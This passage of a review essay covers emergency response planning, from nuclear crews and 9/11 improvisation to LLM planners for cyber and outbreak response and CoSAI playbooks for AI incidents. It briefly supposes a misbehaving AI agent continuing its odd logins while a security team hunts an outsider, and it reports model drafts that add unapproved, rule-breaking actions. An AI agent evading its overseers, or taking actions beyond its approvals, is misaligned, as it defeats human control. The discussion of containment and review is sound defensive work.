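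In 1993, a steam generator tube ruptured at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The crew twice reached the step that depended on the radiation monitors, but the monitors were not in alarm either time, and the crew's training discouraged repeating steps. Eventually the operators, who had realised what was wrong, chose to enter a function-restoration procedure, which gave them another chance to diagnose the rupture. By then the monitors were showing it. The function-restoration procedure made up for the failed diagnosis, but only because the crew decided on its own to use it.

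When 14 Swedish crews faced a version of this accident at Halden, nine departed from the written route to reach the right procedure. In the study's two difficult scenarios, most crews that did this succeeded, while those that followed the text literally usually ran out of time.

The five American crews gave similar results. In a simulated loss of all heat removal through the steam generators, the two strictest crews relied on high-pressure injection for 118 and 137 minutes, and the others for 57 to 96. Only the two strictest crews cooled the reactor enough to put the vessel at risk. But the researchers had designed these accidents so that following the text literally would cause trouble, which accounts for some of the result. Less proficient crews also tend to follow procedures more mechanically, so strictness may partly be a sign of a weak crew rather than the cause of its poor performance.

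In a third study, with six Swedish crews, about 60% of the actions the crews took on their own initiative improved the plant's safety, which is too few to justify letting crews improvise freely. The poor decisions came mostly from gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents. Simulator training usually covers about the first hour, when the written guidance is most detailed, but the hard decisions tend to come later. The sensible remedy seems to be to keep the procedures and run longer exercises with more unusual accidents.

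After Three Mile Island, plants also added a shift technical advisor to each crew to provide an independent view. Massaiu reports that in emergencies these advisors often end up helping the crew follow the procedures instead.

### When the core is already damaged

EDF Energy divides reactor operation into normal operation, emergency operation and severe accident management. Severe accident management begins when the emergency procedures have failed to protect the core, for instance when the core exit temperature stays above 1,200°F after the crew has tried everything in the core cooling procedure. The aim is to keep radioactive material inside the containment and remove the remaining heat. The guidelines are looser than emergency procedures, and engineers outside the control room usually weigh the options, because an action such as adding water may cool the core debris but also produce hydrogen.

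Massaiu doubts that the industry has made these guidelines different enough. They still depend on plant readings, but in a severe accident those readings may be missing or wrong, and nobody can closely predict the course of events.

### Fukushima and the missing readings

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan exposed this dependence. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power, and the instruments in their shared control room stopped working.

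The plant had boiling-water reactors, whose procedures differ in detail from Farley's. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, the American procedures for such reactors are also symptom-based and rely on the plant's instruments to identify what is happening. The Japanese operator's severe accident procedures also assumed working instruments. Without readings, operators have no symptoms to match. Every branch of a status tree requires a yes or a no, with no option for "unknown", whereas HICAP accepted "uncertain" as an answer and had a stored case for it.

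The crew collected car batteries and wired them to the instruments, but some of the readings were wrong. On the first evening, the water gauge at Unit 1 showed a level above the top of the fuel, although the fuel was almost certainly uncovered by then. Heat had probably boiled away the column of water that the gauge used for comparison. Nobody could tell whether the valves were open on the emergency condenser, which was supposed to cool the reactor without pumps, and managers outside the control room believed for hours that it was working. The cores of all three reactors melted.

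A wrong reading does more harm than a missing one, because the crew may act on it. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light and the pressurizer level misled the crew, as the water gauge did at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1. Symptom-based procedures reduce this danger by combining several readings but cannot remove it.

### FLEX: equipment for an unknown disaster

In March 2012 the American regulator ordered every plant to prepare for losing all its normal alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. Each plan had to keep the core and spent fuel cooled and preserve the containment. Under FLEX, the industry's response, crews first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site. Finally, they receive heavier equipment from national centres in Memphis and Phoenix.

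FLEX extends indexing by function from procedures to hardware. A portable pump is useful after a flood, an earthquake or an attack, and it needs only a connection that fits, fuel, a source of water, and people who can reach it. Planners prepare the connections beforehand, so the crew does not have to design them during the accident.

FLEX also covers missing readings, for which the status trees had no branch. Plants must keep instructions for taking essential measurements with portable meters, including where in the plant to connect them. However, a portable meter connected to a gauge like the one at Unit 1 would still show the wrong water level.

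No accident like Fukushima has yet tested the arrangement. The precondition most likely to fail is that crews can get to the equipment and the reactors. At Fukushima, debris slowed the crews, and the explosion at Unit 1 damaged hoses and cables they had just laid. American plants therefore store their equipment where a single disaster is unlikely to destroy all of it, and keep machinery for clearing debris.

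## A chemical plant fire and 11 September 2001: responding without a matching plan

Reactor crews can act before they know the cause of an accident because engineers decided in advance which functions to protect. Most responders are less completely prepared, and in a bad enough event they run out of stored plans and have to improvise.

Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace (2001), in *Decision support for improvisation during emergency response operations*, describe four ways this can happen. The event may change until the plan no longer applies. It may have so many aspects that responders must combine plans nobody meant to combine. One task may tie up resources that another needs. Or a problem may arise that no organisation is responsible for. The second and third are the merging problem that OAKPLAN and similar programs tackled, except that here people must solve it during the emergency.

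### The empty well and the frozen hoses

The archives of the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, include interviews its staff conducted with firefighters soon after a fire at a chemical plant in a small north-eastern town. An explosion and fire in Unit One threatened Unit Two. The temperature was below freezing, and a blizzard dropped ten inches of snow during the operation. The plant manager told the deputy fire chief to keep the fire out of Unit Two. The deputy chief had no set plan for that, but he knew the plant and remembered that the two units had a similar structure.

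His team set up water cannons between the fire and Unit Two and doused Unit One. Once the fire had stabilised, they began "picking", lifting debris and dousing the gap it leaves. A crane lifted the roof of Unit One and then broke down, so the deputy chief called in two more. Water from the dousing flooded the site and froze. Then the flow stopped, and he realised the well was empty. By now the hoses had frozen too, and the crew could not move them without damaging them. They took the tips off, set up again with new hoses at a nearby hydrant and went back to picking. The frozen hoses still lay in the way, so he asked for a forestry truck to carry them to the station.

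| Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| Put water cannons between the fire and Unit Two | Stored |
| Lift debris and douse the gap | Stored |
| Replace the broken crane with two others | Stored, with a substitute of the same kind |
| Move from the empty well to a hydrant | Stored, with a different water source |
| Carry the frozen hoses away on a forestry truck | Stored, with a new means |

Mendonça and colleagues describe only the picking as a planned course of action and only using the truck as improvisation. The other labels are judgements based on their account. No step was wholly new, because clearing an obstruction is routine and the deputy chief changed only what he used to clear it.

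The crew got the water running again by moving to the hydrant, a much more ordinary decision than asking for the truck, and was already back at work when he asked for it. The crew's dousing had caused the ice, so a stored segment for dousing a building in freezing weather should list ice among its effects.

The researchers reconstructed the deputy chief's reasoning from an interview, so they are fairly sure what he did but much less sure how he thought of it. They suggest that he could recall objects by what they can do, and they based some of their proposed software on that idea.

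### Rebuilding New York's operations centre

New York City's emergency operations centre, where city agencies coordinated their work during disasters, was at 7 World Trade Center. On 11 September 2001, staff evacuated the centre after the attack, and the building collapsed late that afternoon. According to SSRC's *Strength of a City*, the city still managed the response through the most intense phase of the crisis, although the attack was worse than anything in its worst-case plans.

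The city had no backup centre and no plan for replacing the one it had lost. Emergency managers worked first from a library at the Police Academy and then from Pier 92, a cruise-ship pier on the Hudson River where they had already scheduled a bioterrorism exercise for 12 September. They set up computers, fax machines, printers, desks and carpet there.

Kendra and Wachtendorf, in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, draw on more than 750 hours of observation by the Disaster Research Center, which began fieldwork within two days of the attacks and continued for two months. They found that the agencies were re-creating working relationships from the city's earlier drills and adjusting them daily. SSRC's *Improvising Disaster in the City of Jazz*, a 2005 essay by the same two researchers, also credits preparations for Y2K, the computer failures many people feared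 at the start of 2000, with teaching each agency what the others could do. The city rebuilt its emergency operations centre largely from the memory of its staff, who knew what it was for and who belonged in it, and had only to find the rooms and equipment.

### What New York invented

Other parts of the response went further beyond what the city had practised. The old centre had computers for making maps, but the mapping operation grew much larger at Pier 92. Professors and students from local colleges worked alongside city specialists and staff from ESRI, a mapping software company. Responders needed maps because roads had closed, washing stations for vehicles had been set up, and a hotel had become a rest area. They could order a map at a customer service desk and collect it later. When requests piled up, ESRI staff in California helped to build an online queue.

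The city also had to control who entered the site, and it had lost its standard visitor badges with the building. At first a government identity card was enough. From 15 September the Office of Emergency Management issued printed paper badges, which anyone could have copied. Over the next few weeks, while the paper badges were in use, it moved to plastic ones with a photograph, a job title and codes for the areas the holder could enter.

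Of the tasks in the response, the evacuation by boat came closest to being new, because nobody had evacuated Manhattan by water before. Coast Guard officials estimated that about 500,000 people left that way. Circle Line, a tour boat company, moved about 30,000 people on six boats, and its senior vice president said that the company "just started doing it". Coast Guard officers gave arriving vessels their assignments, first from a harbour pilots' boat and then from a cutter.

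One Coast Guard officer called the evacuation ad hoc. Another described it as an extension of an existing search and rescue plan, written for accidents such as a ferry disaster with thousands of people in the water. Both seem fair. The crews knew how to load a boat and cross the harbour, and some of the organisation had a precedent, but the scale and the mixture of tugs, ferries, dinner cruisers and private craft did not.

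On 11 September, the Coast Guard helped by letting its inspectors at the waterfront use their own judgement about whether passenger vessels could carry more people than their certificates allowed. Overloading a boat was dangerous, but so was leaving people behind, and the inspectors could see both the boat and the crowd. A stored plan can allow for such decisions by naming who may relax a limit and under what conditions. The Coast Guard later began writing down the procedures that had emerged, so future planners can start from them.

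There was also no plan for clearing the site, from which crews removed 1.6 million tons of material (Hendela and Mendonça, 2004, *Innovation in Demolition*). Organisations that had played little part in disaster planning took on the job, using contractors they knew from ordinary work. Kendra and Wachtendorf found the same pattern in a study of a 1970 fire in southern California, where volunteers ran a support service for evacuees and firefighters. Answering telephones, unloading trucks and making lists were everyday tasks, and only the way the volunteers organised them was new.

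### What improvising cost

Improvisers can cause problems for one another. One supervisor of contract workers had about 20 temporary badges but needed more than 20 people in a building. He sent 20 workers in, had one bring the badges back out, and used them to admit another 19. This worked because the badges carried no names, and it sped up inspections and repairs. Kendra and Wachtendorf present this as a creative way around a shortage, but it also weakened the control the badges were meant to provide. In an emergency, the city might not have known how many people were inside.

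Disagreements between city departments also took time. Trucks were leaving the site covered in hazardous dust and carrying debris hot enough to set their tarpaulins on fire. The health department wanted washing stations immediately, while the construction department wanted to design heated ones that would still work in December. The departments argued bitterly about this several weeks after the attack, and the city eventually built the custom equipment.

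The Office of Emergency Management also introduced E-Team, a program for tracking requests and deliveries, in the middle of the response. It had chosen the program shortly before the attack, but few of the people at Pier 92 had used it. A logistics officer complained, reasonably, that an emergency was a bad time for new software. But the program reduced duplicate deliveries, and the staff were experienced with it by November, when American Airlines Flight 587 crashed after leaving Kennedy airport. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how long the emergency lasts, because in one that is over in a day, staff would go through the training and get little of the benefit.

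### Three views of preparation and habit

The sociologist Gary Kreps argued in 1991 that preparing does not make responders less flexible, and that even a modest effort to prepare makes them better at improvising. New York is good evidence for this. The drills had given people the ability to rebuild the centre, even though they had not covered its loss.

New Orleans is a difficult case for Kreps's claim. *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, by McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues, points out that the city had a very detailed plan before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and could not carry it out. The SSRC essay describes truck drivers who reached their destinations with ice and then telephoned head office for instructions instead of unloading. Kendra and Wachtendorf argue that the document matters less than the process of writing it, in which agencies learn what the others can do. This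 explanation saves Kreps's claim only by narrowing it to one kind of preparation. Kendra and Wachtendorf were also writing within weeks of the storm, mostly from news reports, and said that systematic research was still needed. New York and New Orleans differ in too many other ways, including how much of each city was flooded, for the comparison to be conclusive.

McEntire and colleagues cite research in which heavy reliance on plans held back emergency managers' initiative, particularly when the plans followed a military model with fixed procedures and central command. But Mendonça, Beroggi and colleagues (2006) write in *Designing gaming simulations for the assessment of group decision support systems* that responders who follow existing plans have repeatedly reacted faster and coordinated better, with fewer casualties. Both findings can be true, because a fixed procedure helps in the events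 its writers foresaw and hinders responders in others.

The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced people under pressure tend to recognise features of past problems in the present one and act accordingly, much as a program retrieves a case. The deputy chief's memory that Unit Two resembled Unit One is a small example. Klein did not think recognition was always enough, and he wrote that teams can go wrong both by sticking rigidly to someone else's plan and by departing from it when they should not.

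Karl Weick, who studied organisations, saw the danger in the same habit. His 1993 study re-examined the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 firefighters in Montana in August 1949. The crew had expected a fire they could control by ten the next morning, and they held on to that expectation for too long. When the fire came towards them, the foreman burned off a patch of grass and lay down in the ashes. He survived, but his men did not understand what he was doing and ran. Weick concluded that nobody should expect creativity from people in mortal danger, and that a team may mistake an emergency for a kind it knows how to handle.

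Klein and Weick describe the same process with different results, depending on whether somebody notices that the match is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island mistook their situation for a familiar problem, too much water. A security team that has drilled for intruders could similarly mistake an AI agent's odd logins for a thief using stolen passwords, and search for an outsider while the agent carries on. One precaution is to list in each stored segment the observations that would show it does not apply, so that the team can check for them even when it feels most certain.

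Mann Gulch also shows that a good improvisation can fail to help others if they don't understand it, a point neither Kreps nor Klein stresses. The foreman's improvisation saved only him, because nobody else could make sense of it in time. The New York agencies and boat crews, by contrast, mostly shared an idea of what they were trying to achieve.

### Searching by what a thing can do

Improvisation raises two questions, when to leave the plan and how to build something else, and Mendonça (2007), in *Decision support for improvisation in response to extreme events*, used a case from the World Trade Center response to work out what software would need in order to help with both. Mendonça, Hu and Gu, in *Cognitive-level Support for Improvisation in Emergency Response*, list the resulting requirements. The software should:

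- recognise that an event is one nobody planned for
- find a stored procedure to start from
- build a new procedure out of it
- check that responders can carry it out in time
- communicate with the people in charge
- reason about systems that depend on each other

The 2001 proposal centred on a shared workspace, which computer scientists call a blackboard. Every person and program on the team can read it and post to it. The design came from earlier programs, including Guardian.

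Guardian's developers tested it on monitoring and diagnosing emergency room patients in real time. Each stored behaviour has a trigger, such as a sudden rise in blood pressure. When several behaviours are triggered at once, a scheduler picks the one that best fits the current plan. The program can also suspend that plan and return to it later, much as the deputy chief left the picking to deal with the water and then went back.

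The other idea was to search by function. A responder would enter what needed doing, and the program would list ways to do it. For the frozen hoses, searching for "transport hoses" might return a list of vehicles, while "remove an obstruction" might return the option of dragging the hoses to one side, which needs no truck. Because the wording of the goal decides which options appear, a team that gets a poor list should restate the goal more broadly.

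Some improvisations only substitute one resource for another, while others need a new procedure. In *Design for Improvisation in Computer-Based Emergency Response Systems*, Mendonça and Fiedrich give an example of each from working emergency services: using a school bus instead of ambulances for a mass evacuation, and using fire engines as mobile showers after a chemical exposure. Software can find the bus fairly easily because it is another vehicle that carries people. To suggest the fire engines, it would need a record that they can spray people as well as fires.

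### Trials in Rotterdam and after

The researchers tried these ideas with commanders at the Port of Rotterdam, whose hazard area held about a million people. Teams of five to seven, from services such as fire, police and ambulance, met for six sessions of two to three hours, with two exercises in each. The exercise staff could introduce unexpected events. The software's help ranged from none to recommended procedures. In a preliminary analysis, Mendonça and colleagues reported that teams with assistance investigated new courses of action.

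Later results were less encouraging. In *Evaluating support for improvisation in simulated emergency scenarios*, Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace (2003) report that in studies with responders from the port, the software may have had an uneven influence on how effective solutions were and had no influence on how unusual they were. The second finding matters less, because it is more important for a solution to work than to be original. But given the uneven influence on effectiveness, the trials gave commanders no good reason to rely on the software.

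By 2007 the researchers had moved to a model of how a person improvises, which they ran in a simulation of a cargo ship fire with an oil spill. When a course of action becomes impossible, the model proposes a replacement. In their example, the plan calls for a pumper truck, but that truck is busy. The model finds five free vehicles and compares each with the original on five equally weighted features: type of object, broader group, the service it belongs to, site and the goals it can serve. A second pumper truck matches on four features, a helicopter on two and each of three ambulances on one, so the model picks the pumper truck.

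That is sensible, but any dispatcher would have done the same. The model also left people to decide when to abandon the plan, which is the harder question. Weick's warning is about that decision. Time pressure makes it harder, and Mendonça and colleagues expected severity and haste to discourage responders from considering that an event might be one nobody had planned for. They had not yet validated the model, and expected it to be used only in simulations for the time being.

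The model also searched for substitutes only within the same group, and it put vehicles and boats in different groups. On 11 September the harbour pilots' boat *New York* refuelled fire trucks from the water. A program searching for a replacement fuel truck under those rules would not have found the boat.

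## GRETA and language models: drafting plans from large records

The planning programs of the 1990s searched small, hand-coded libraries, such as the handful of plans DIAL started from. Emergency services hold far larger records, but mostly as free text, which those programs could not read. Researchers have since built software that searches such text, and now use language models to draft plans from the results.

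### GRETA and the German relief records

The German Federal Agency for Technical Relief (THW) clears debris, supplies electricity and builds bridges after disasters. Its officers plan operations by hand, and the details of earlier operations are in documents that are hard to search. *From Data to Action* (2024), by Janzen, Gdanitz and colleagues, describes GRETA, a prototype that recommends how to staff a new operation. They built it from records of 157,450 operations between 2012 and 2022.

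GRETA stores each operation as a graph, with labelled links to the facts about it: the event, the place, who asked for help, the tasks, the helpers and their units, the vehicles and the duration. Other links join operations with the same type of event and location. The planner picks an event and a task, and the program follows the links to every operation that has both labels. It does not rank operations by similarity.

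For the event "flood" and the task "secure operation site", the program found 306 operations. It recommended 12 helpers, 135 hours of work and a duration of 10 hours 32 minutes, and listed units such as debris clearance. It seems to calculate each figure separately, since 12 people working that long would put in only about 126 hours. The result is closer to a staffing estimate than to a plan. It reflects what THW usually sends to a flood, which may be too little for an unusual one. It also does not show whether the 306 operations went well.

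The team deleted incomplete entries and merged duplicates, which left 31,118 operations. It then inferred which units had taken part in each operation by comparing the operation's description with the tasks each kind of unit can do, accepting a match at a similarity of 60%. That left 15,274 operations, under a tenth of the original number. GRETA therefore recommends units whose listed tasks resemble the old descriptions, and these may not be the units that did the work.

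Janzen and colleagues planned to judge GRETA by planning time and by the accuracy and completeness of the plans. They conclude that it helps with all three, but they give no figures for any of them and left a trial with experienced THW officers to future work. The case study shows that a team can make a large, untidy archive searchable by discarding most of it, but it is still unknown whether officers then write better plans.

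### Comparing texts by their embeddings

To match operations with units, the team used text embeddings, which have since become a standard way to search for past cases. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a trained model computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (sum of the products of numbers in the same position) ÷ (length of the first list × length of the second)

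The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding has only two numbers. "Isolate the host" gets (3, 4), "cut the server off from the network" gets (4, 3), and "order more blankets" gets (4, −3). The first two have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, although they share almost no words. The first and third have a similarity of (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0.

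Embeddings remove the need to write questions and answers for every case, which HICAP's library required. But they reduce the comparison between two texts to a single similarity score. Two incident reports that differ only in whether the backups are intact or encrypted will probably score as near-identical, even though a plan to restore from backup works only if the backups are intact. Liberatore's dead button is an extreme case of this problem.

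In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the instructions of a language model, which then writes the answer. The survey *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025) cites 2023 work on prompting language models to write disaster response plans, and describes retrieval from verified documents as a way to reduce invented content.

### What the model gets to read

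The simplest approach is to split documents by length. *AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025) used 125 web pages about cyberattacks and, as a separate library, 100 made-up news stories about security teams handling an incident. Its program split the texts into pieces of up to 5,000 characters, with an overlap of 500 so that less is lost at the cuts. It stored an embedding of each piece and by default returned the three best matches for a query. A piece cut this way may contain the end of one procedure and the start of another, without the preconditions of either.

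Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiPlanAgent*, prepared their segments much more carefully. Their system drafts responses to disease outbreaks in Shanghai. They turned more than 40 official documents on eight diseases into separate actions, each with a trigger, instructions, a responsible body, a time limit and an end condition. One action for dengue fever is to trace the patient's movements over the 14 days before the illness began. A confirmed, suspected or clinically diagnosed case triggers it, and the local disease control centre has 24 hours to finish.

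EpiPlanAgent finds these actions by disease name rather than with embeddings. A language model identifies the disease from the outbreak report, and the program fetches every action stored under that name. The model then checks the report against the triggers, one condition at a time, and writes the task list. This is a form of precondition checking, but the model can misread the report.

In Jiang, Huang and colleagues' *STAIR* (2026), a system for responding to cyberattacks, each record describes one action from an earlier simulated attack. The record includes the information the system had just before the action, the stage of the response (such as containment or restoration) and the action's effect. The system determines the effect by running checks before and after the action, such as whether a malicious process is still running and whether the website still works. It then labels the action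 effective, ineffective or high-risk.

For a new attack, STAIR takes records from the same stage and ranks them by embedding similarity, type of attack and past results. It then gives the model up to three effective actions and three high-risk ones. In an attack on a website's database, the retrieved records listed blocking the malicious queries as effective and shutting the site down as high-risk, because a shutdown had stopped an earlier attack but also taken the service offline. A plan library needs this kind of note about the damage a step can do, and in STAIR software writes it.

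A fourth system, described by Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, searches for facts instead of plans. It extracts identifiers such as vulnerability numbers from system logs and looks them up in threat databases. With this information, the model can recommend the specific fix for a vulnerability discovered after its training, instead of just "isolate host".

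### With and without retrieval

The three cybersecurity studies also ran their systems with retrieval switched off.

| Study | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Anwar | Games won, average of eight kinds of team | 27% | 44% with web pages, 54% with news stories |
| Jiang and colleagues | Overall defence score, from 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Hammar and colleagues | Average recovery time in steps | 14.7 | 13.5 |
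| Hammar and colleagues | Failed recoveries | 4.1% | 3.0% |

Liu and Anwar report the largest gain, but it is the least convincing. Teams of five language-model agents played a card game in which they had ten turns to uncover the four hidden stages of an attack. On each turn they chose an investigation procedure and rolled a die. After a failed roll, another agent, the game master, wrote a search query and passed on the results. But the game master had access to the hidden attack, so its queries may have given hints. The news stories were based on the same cards as the test games, though in different combinations.

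STAIR's result is better evidence. Jiang and colleagues ran 14 simulated attacks ten times each. Without the library, the score for keeping legitimate services running fell from 1.00 to 0.70, so the warnings about high-risk actions probably mattered a lot. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent tested with the same underlying model and no library, scored 0.86. That was slightly more than STAIR without its library, which suggests that STAIR's lead depends on the stored records. But the same team built the attacks, the checks and the library, and a real company's network would resemble the stored cases less.

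Hammar and colleagues found that retrieval mattered less than training. They first trained a small model on 68,000 incidents paired with responses, and without that training the average recovery time nearly doubled, to 25.7 steps. Retrieval may have mattered less because the training had already taught the model much of what a case library would offer. The base models in this study and in Liu and Anwar's date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's much stronger models may gain less from retrieval.

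Mao and colleagues tested EpiPlanAgent with 25 public health professionals, some of whom planned by hand while the others used the system. The manual plans contained 68.7% of the actions on an expert checklist and took 24.5 minutes on average. The system's plans contained 78.0% at the first attempt and 82.4% after a round of simulated expert feedback, and took about a minute and a half. But the checklist and part of the system's library both came from national guidelines, so a system that copies its library accurately will score well.

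Some studies measure the wording of a draft instead of its effect. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports that retrieval increased the overlap between drafts and experts' reports on network intrusions by 32.5% for single words and 126.4% for two-word phrases. Shared phrases like "rate limiting" suggest that a draft is on the right subject, but they don't show that its steps would work on the network under attack.

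### When nothing in the store resembles the incident

The evidence is thinnest for novel incidents. Jiang and colleagues included two test attacks from families absent from the library, but they report only an average over all 14. The overall average was 0.95, so the two unfamiliar attacks must have averaged at least about 0.65, even if the 12 familiar ones all scored a perfect 1. Recovery averaged 0.91, so the unfamiliar attacks could have averaged as little as 0.37 on that measure. STAIR averaged 1.00 for attack suppression, so it did stop the unfamiliar attacks, but it may have left a lot of the repair undone.

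All 16 of Mao and colleagues' test outbreaks involved diseases in the library. They acknowledge that the system is limited when a new pathogen has no guidelines yet. Their instructions may make this worse, because the model must choose from a list of eight diseases with no "none of these" option. Given a report of an unknown respiratory illness, the model might choose influenza or COVID-19, and the program would then fetch a full set of official actions for the wrong disease.

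Designers must decide what a system does when it finds no match, and they faced this decision before language models. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2007), in *A Quick Emergency Response Plan Generation System Combining CBR and RBR*, built a planner for floods and city emergencies that searched past cases first. If it found no good match, it worked out a plan from rules and stored the result. *DEFENGRAPH* (2026) describes a different fallback for cyberattacks.

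| System | How it searches | If no stored case fits |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' planner | Similarity to past emergencies | It reasons from rules. |
| GRETA | Event and task labels | It has no operations to base a recommendation on. |
| EpiPlanAgent | Name of the disease | The model is still told to choose one of eight diseases. |
| STAIR | Stage, then embeddings and type of attack | It offers the nearest records it has. |
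| *DEFENGRAPH* | Similar cases, including ones on other machines | It gives the model a map of the network around the affected machine. |

STAIR's cutoff excludes only records with a similarity below 0.05. Two descriptions of cyberattacks will rarely score that low, so the model will nearly always receive a record, even if it is a poor match. None of these studies measures how often a model copies a poor match too closely. The fallback in *DEFENGRAPH* looks safer, because the model gets true facts about the affected system instead of a plan for a different incident.

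A planner can still be useful without past cases. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues ran STAIR with the library turned off on a simulated company network under continuous attack. STAIR reduced the penalties for damage by 37% compared with no defence, while Claude Code with the same model reduced them by 11%. STAIR keeps a running record of what has been attacked and what remains unrepaired, which may explain the difference.

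### Invented steps and missing steps

Hammar and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if it brings recovery no closer, such as patching a vulnerability that the system doesn't have. In their tests on 25 recorded attacks and five false alarms, the figure for hallucinated actions was 8.4 for their own system and between 11.1 and 12.3 for three larger models. They label it a percentage, but in nearly every row of their results it is about five lower than the recovery time, so it looks more like a count. If so, more than half of the average recovery time went on steps that achieved nothing.

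*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on real incidents. Two language models drafted responses to 200 closed cases from a security team in the financial sector, without retrieving past cases. They could choose from only five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address, or restore a machine. Each model drafted a response to every case twice, once with the team's rules in its instructions and once without, for a total of 800 drafts.

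The drafts contained 74% to 81% of the steps the analysts had taken. Across the 800 drafts, the models left out 515 password resets that the analysts had carried out and added 431 restorations that the analysts had not. Restoring a machine too early can destroy evidence, and it required an approval that none of the drafts had. When the rules were added to the instructions, the share of drafts that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

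None of the analysts' own plans broke a rule, but the comparison favors the analysts. Barbieri and colleagues inferred the analysts' approvals from the type of task, without access to approval logs. They also counted a drafted restoration as a violation even if an analyst would have sent it for approval.

Retrieval does not prevent omissions either. In one STAIR run, the system stopped an attack through the Shellshock vulnerability and blocked a repeat, but never audited the machine's administrator privileges. Jiang and colleagues explain that the system tracks problems the model has identified but cannot make the model identify all of them. EpiPlanAgent's final plans still lacked about 18% of the required actions. An omission is harder for a reviewer to spot than an invented step because it leaves no text to check.

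### Rule checks, simulators and human approval

A language model can write a plausible plan without checking its preconditions, and may rely on people or equipment that don't exist. The simplest defence against made-up resources is a fixed list of allowed operations. STAIR's model can use only 33 types of operation, and the program checks the details of each one before running it. In a novel incident, though, a fixed list rules out useful improvisations, such as using fire engines as showers, as well as invented steps.

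Rule checks work well for what the rules cover. Barbieri and colleagues ran every draft through an ordinary program that removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) without removing any step that the analysts had also taken. The program could also insert missing steps, such as collecting evidence before a restoration, but none of the 200 cases called for this. No rule required password resets, so the 515 omissions remained.

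Simulation can catch errors that no rule covers. The 2025 system by Hammar and colleagues uses a language model to propose three actions at each step and simulate the rest of the recovery after each, then picks the action with the shortest simulated recovery. Without this step, failed recoveries rose from 3.0% to 7.8%. But the same model both proposes and evaluates the actions. If it invents an action 30% of the time and these errors are independent, all three proposals should be inventions only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). In the experiment, the rate of invented actions fell more slowly than this calculation predicts as the number of proposals grew, partly because the team ran only three simulations per proposal.

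In a follow-up, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, let the system decline to answer. The model predicts how many steps would remain after each proposed action, and the system measures how far the predictions agree:

consistency = exp(−β × average squared distance of the predictions from their mean)

The constant β sets how much disagreement between predictions lowers the consistency value. With β = 0.1, predictions of 4, 5 and 6 steps give a consistency of 0.94, while predictions of 2, 5 and 11 give 0.25. If the value is at or below a threshold, the system tests its best proposal in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) or asks an expert, then tries again with that feedback. Recovery times were up to 30% shorter than with leading models used on their own.

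Hammar and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold keeps the risk of acting on an invented step below any chosen limit. The proof assumes that the new incident comes from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold, an assumption that a novel incident may violate. A model can also be consistently wrong. A digital twin has to exist beforehand, and for a misbehaving AI agent it would have to include the agent and every service the agent can reach.

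These limits leave human approval as the last safeguard. Hammar and colleagues advised in 2025 that people should validate most actions before anyone carries them out. *DisasterBench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan disaster-response workflows, similarly warns that the systems it evaluates are not ready for deployment. Yet neither Hammar and colleagues nor Barbieri and colleagues measured how many bad steps a human reviewer catches. Drafts are ready in a minute and a half, so an officer may spend longer reviewing a plan than the system took to write it, and a fluent copy of the wrong plan is easy to approve in a hurry. Showing the stored case and its preconditions next to each step would give the officer something specific to check.

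## The CoSAI playbooks: building a library of response steps for AI failures

Public incident records give so little detail about responses that a team building a library of response steps for AI failures has to start from a handful of published documents. The most concrete is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open. It is a guide for security teams with six sample playbooks, each a set of response steps for one kind of incident. The October 2025 version is still the only one on the publication list CoSAI (2026) posted the following summer.

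*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks work on such playbooks third for cost-effectiveness in its agenda for the field. It also distinguishes companies by role. A company that uses someone else's model can disable the affected application and call the provider, while the provider can also return the model to an earlier version or freeze its training. A plan segment written for a provider may therefore have preconditions that a customer can't meet.

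### What goes into a playbook

In CoSAI's outline, a playbook describes the incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity and whom to tell. It then lists containment steps, recovery steps and prepared messages.

Containment depends on how the AI system works. For a plain chatbot, the team might filter inputs more strictly. They can reset the memory of a system that remembers past conversations, cut off the suspect source if the system looks up documents, and disable an agent's tools. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, because steps such as resetting the memory destroy evidence.

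CoSAI presents its samples in CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format for security playbooks that both people and software can read. OASIS's 2023 specification, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, defines eight types of playbook and 22 activities, and states which activities each type must, should or may include. CoSAI reproduces the specification's table of these rules, which is simplified here. An indicator is an observable sign of a threat, such as a known malicious address.

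| Type | Purpose | Must include | Should or may include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find a known threat | Match indicators | Scan systems |
| Investigation | Find out what an event affected | Identify indicators | Scan systems, analyse collected data |
| Mitigation | Limit damage until a full fix is possible | Eliminate the risk | Restrict access, disconnect a system |
| Remediation | Return systems to normal | Restore capabilities | Revert a system, restore data |
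| Notification | Inform people | Compose the message | Choose the audience and channel, deliver the message |
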